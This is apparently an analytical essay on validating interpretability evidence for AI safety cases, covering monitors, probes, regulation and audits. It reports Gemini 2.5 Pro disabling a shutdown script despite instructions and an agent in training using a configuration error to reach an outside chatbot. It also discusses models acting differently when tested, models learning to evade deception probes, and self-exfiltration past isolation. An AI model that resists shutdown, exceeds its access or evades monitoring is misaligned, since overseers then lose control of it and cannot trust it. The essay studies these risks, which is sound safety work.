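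日本時事新聞 describes the safeguards OpenAI uses at three stages, and none of them is an attribution method that would need checking. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not consider alignment alone reliable enough to prevent harm. Before employees use a model outside the isolated environment, the model has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. Some of these tests look for specific failures, such as evading security restrictions, and others replay records of past programming work. For its most capable models, OpenAI adds outside testing before public release.

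OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes on activations as the first layer of the company's monitoring, followed by a model that reviews flagged activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. The company evaluates the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has testers try to defeat it, and audits current internal traffic. These are the right kinds of check for a claim about a monitor. The audits are especially useful because they can reveal misses that nobody thought to simulate.

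The claim should also cover the response, because a detection rate alone doesn't measure how long it takes to stop a model after detection. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

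Internal evidence may soon have to support more of these safety cases. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to monitor models a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases. It notes that developers could monitor actions or activations, but OpenAI has so far also relied on the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought.

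Written reasoning is less useful for monitoring when a model can solve problems without writing its reasoning down, or when it can control what it writes. Better base models and some architecture changes improved the first ability, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. The measures of both abilities are imperfect, but together they suggest that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more capable. If OpenAI replaces some of that monitoring with activation probes, errors in the probes will matter more.

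### Rules and reporting standards

Regulators have so far written broad requirements that do not specify a null model or a detection rate. Mukundan and colleagues point to Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which will require developers of high-risk systems to consider their assumptions about what the data measure and represent. Other articles cover accuracy, robustness and human oversight. In the United States, the voluntary risk management playbook of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes construct, internal and external validity and lists spurious correlations as something to check. A regulator could use either text to ask how a developer validated a deception probe, but neither specifies which control to run.

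Companies also write their own frameworks to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act and models subject to California's frontier AI law. It sometimes extends to models that OpenAI uses only internally, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. Evidence from inside the model would be most useful for that concern, since the model's behaviour in tests may not represent its behaviour elsewhere.

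Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for attributions over input features. It is built around five choices: how to define a missing feature, what to compare the input with, which path to follow between them, how to perturb the input, and which quantity to pass backwards through the network. Not every method involves all five. Reporting these choices lets another researcher repeat the analysis and see what the scores measure, but it doesn't show that the scores are right. A fully documented guided backpropagation map can still show only the outline of the object in the image.

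The checklist also leaves out most of the information needed to support a claim about internal mechanisms, because Sarpong and Commey exclude mechanistic interpretability from their survey. For a circuit, the equivalent information would include the type of ablation, the contrasting prompts, the size of the search and the results of the controls.

### Is usefulness enough?

The dead-salmon paper's statistical approach suggests requiring every interpretability result to include a comparison with null models and an estimate of its uncertainty. Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposes a different test, whether a method helps with a real task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks researchers to choose an ultimate goal and then an objective proxy task that gives feedback on progress towards it. The team bases this advice partly on its own work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).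 It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations with a given number of features, without knowing how accurate an SAE had to be to be useful. It learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had expected probes based on SAE features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but found that this was largely false. It then made SAE research a lower priority, though it still considered SAEs useful for discovering unexpected things in a model.

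The team also recommends trying simple methods first. They observed Gemini 2.5 Pro disabling a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need attribution. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws a similar lesson from Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

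Critics argue that people will optimize the proxy and lose sight of the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, considers this the main risk of the approach. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that researchers who measure both understanding and performance end up caring only about performance. It cites the language models trained to describe activations in words. Users of these models can't trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented. The DeepMind team had raised the problem itself, using the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but fail on strategic deception.

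Even when no one optimizes for a benchmark, it can also mislead if it has no suitable null. Suppose auditors find hidden behaviours in 35% of models by chatting with them, and in 50% when they also have a tool that lists active features. The lists might help because they reveal something about the model, or merely because they suggest topics to ask about. To test this, some auditors could be given feature lists from an unrelated model as a placebo. If they also succeeded 50% of the time, the tool would still be useful for audits, but a safety case could not cite its features as evidence about the model's mechanism.

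The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. The DeepMind team wants researchers to compare any method they propose with baselines, one kind of which is a null model, and it counts a falsifiable prediction about a model as a proxy task. A developer who uses a probe as a monitor needs to show that it succeeds on realistic cases, and it hardly matters whether the probe reads the true cause. To support a claim that a mechanism is present or causes a behaviour, the developer needs to show more than usefulness, because misleading attributions can also be useful.

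Claims of absence are the hardest for the pragmatic approach, because the real task has no known answer to score against. Planted behaviours are the obvious proxy. The DeepMind team endorses exercises in which auditors look for a hidden goal, but warns that models constructed this way may have quirks that don't generalize. Both views therefore depend on the assumption that real cases resemble planted ones.

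### Doubts about safety engineering

Some critics question whether safety cases suit AI systems at all, and Lee and colleagues explain why the traditional version fits poorly. Engineers build an aircraft to a specification and can list the ways its parts might fail, while AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training. Evaluations often lack a correct answer to compare with, and a company that builds on another company's model may not control when that model changes. After such a change, an attribution study of the old version would be evidence about a different system.

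Unlike an aircraft component, a model may behave differently because someone is testing it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This weakens behavioural evidence in particular and is a good reason to look inside the model. But a model that recognizes a test may also compute something different, so activations recorded during the test could be unrepresentative too.

Safety engineers have responded by adapting safety cases to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reconsiders the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes an approach that covers the whole system. The wider scope matters for interpretability because the model is only one part of the system that has to be safe. Suppose a clean audit leaves a 4% chance that a model would try to copy itself to an outside server, and isolation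 would stop 99% of such attempts. The chance of a successful attempt is then about 0.04%, provided the model makes at most one attempt and a model that evades the audit is no better than others at escaping isolation. The developer would need evidence for that last condition too, because a highly capable model might well be able to evade the audit and escape.

The criticisms weaken the claim that safety cases provide high assurance more than they weaken the case for using their structure. Writing down why an attribution supports a claim is useful even if it shows that the support is very weak. Clymer expects most of the value of safety cases to come from making researchers think more clearly.

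### Cost, gaming and false assurance

Null models usually take so little work for an ordinary probe that the effort is a weak reason to omit them. Known-mechanism tests take more, because someone has to fine-tune a copy of the model for every planted case, train some copies to conceal the behaviour, and repeat the audit on each one. Showing a detection rate above 95% takes 59 successes without a miss. This is a lot of work for an exploratory finding that an investigator will confirm by other means, but it seems proportionate when a developer wants to release a frontier model partly because an audit found nothing.

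A developer can also game the tests without inventing data, by trying several methods and reporting only the one that scores best. A method with a true detection rate of 86% has about a 5% chance of finding all 20 planted cases. If a developer tries ten such methods and their results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one gets a perfect score, even though each misses 14% of cases on average. The developer should therefore choose the method on one set of planted cases and measure its detection rate on new ones, preferably prepared by outsiders who keep the answers secret. The developer should also choose the null model before seeing the new results, since they could otherwise pick a weak one.

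Training can also lead to gaming that nobody intended. If a developer trains a model to avoid setting off a deception probe, the model may stop deceiving people or may learn to deceive them in a way the probe misses. Tests of the probe from before this training would not distinguish the two outcomes. OpenAI's description of its monitoring system treats this as a separate design problem, namely how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they do.

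Requiring checks could also give people too much confidence. A developer building a safety case has a reason to look for supporting evidence, and *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* warns that this invites motivated reasoning. A regulator might assume that a method's heatmaps are accurate because it passed a weight-randomization test, although noise can pass the same test. But without any required checks, readers have only the developer's account of a plausible-looking heatmap.

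The wording of the result can reduce this risk. "We found no evidence of sabotage" could describe a thorough search or a very weak one. "The method found 17 of 20 planted cases of sabotage, all with known triggers, and nothing in the released model" lets readers calculate a lower bound of about 66% on the detection rate and see that the tests did not cover unknown triggers.
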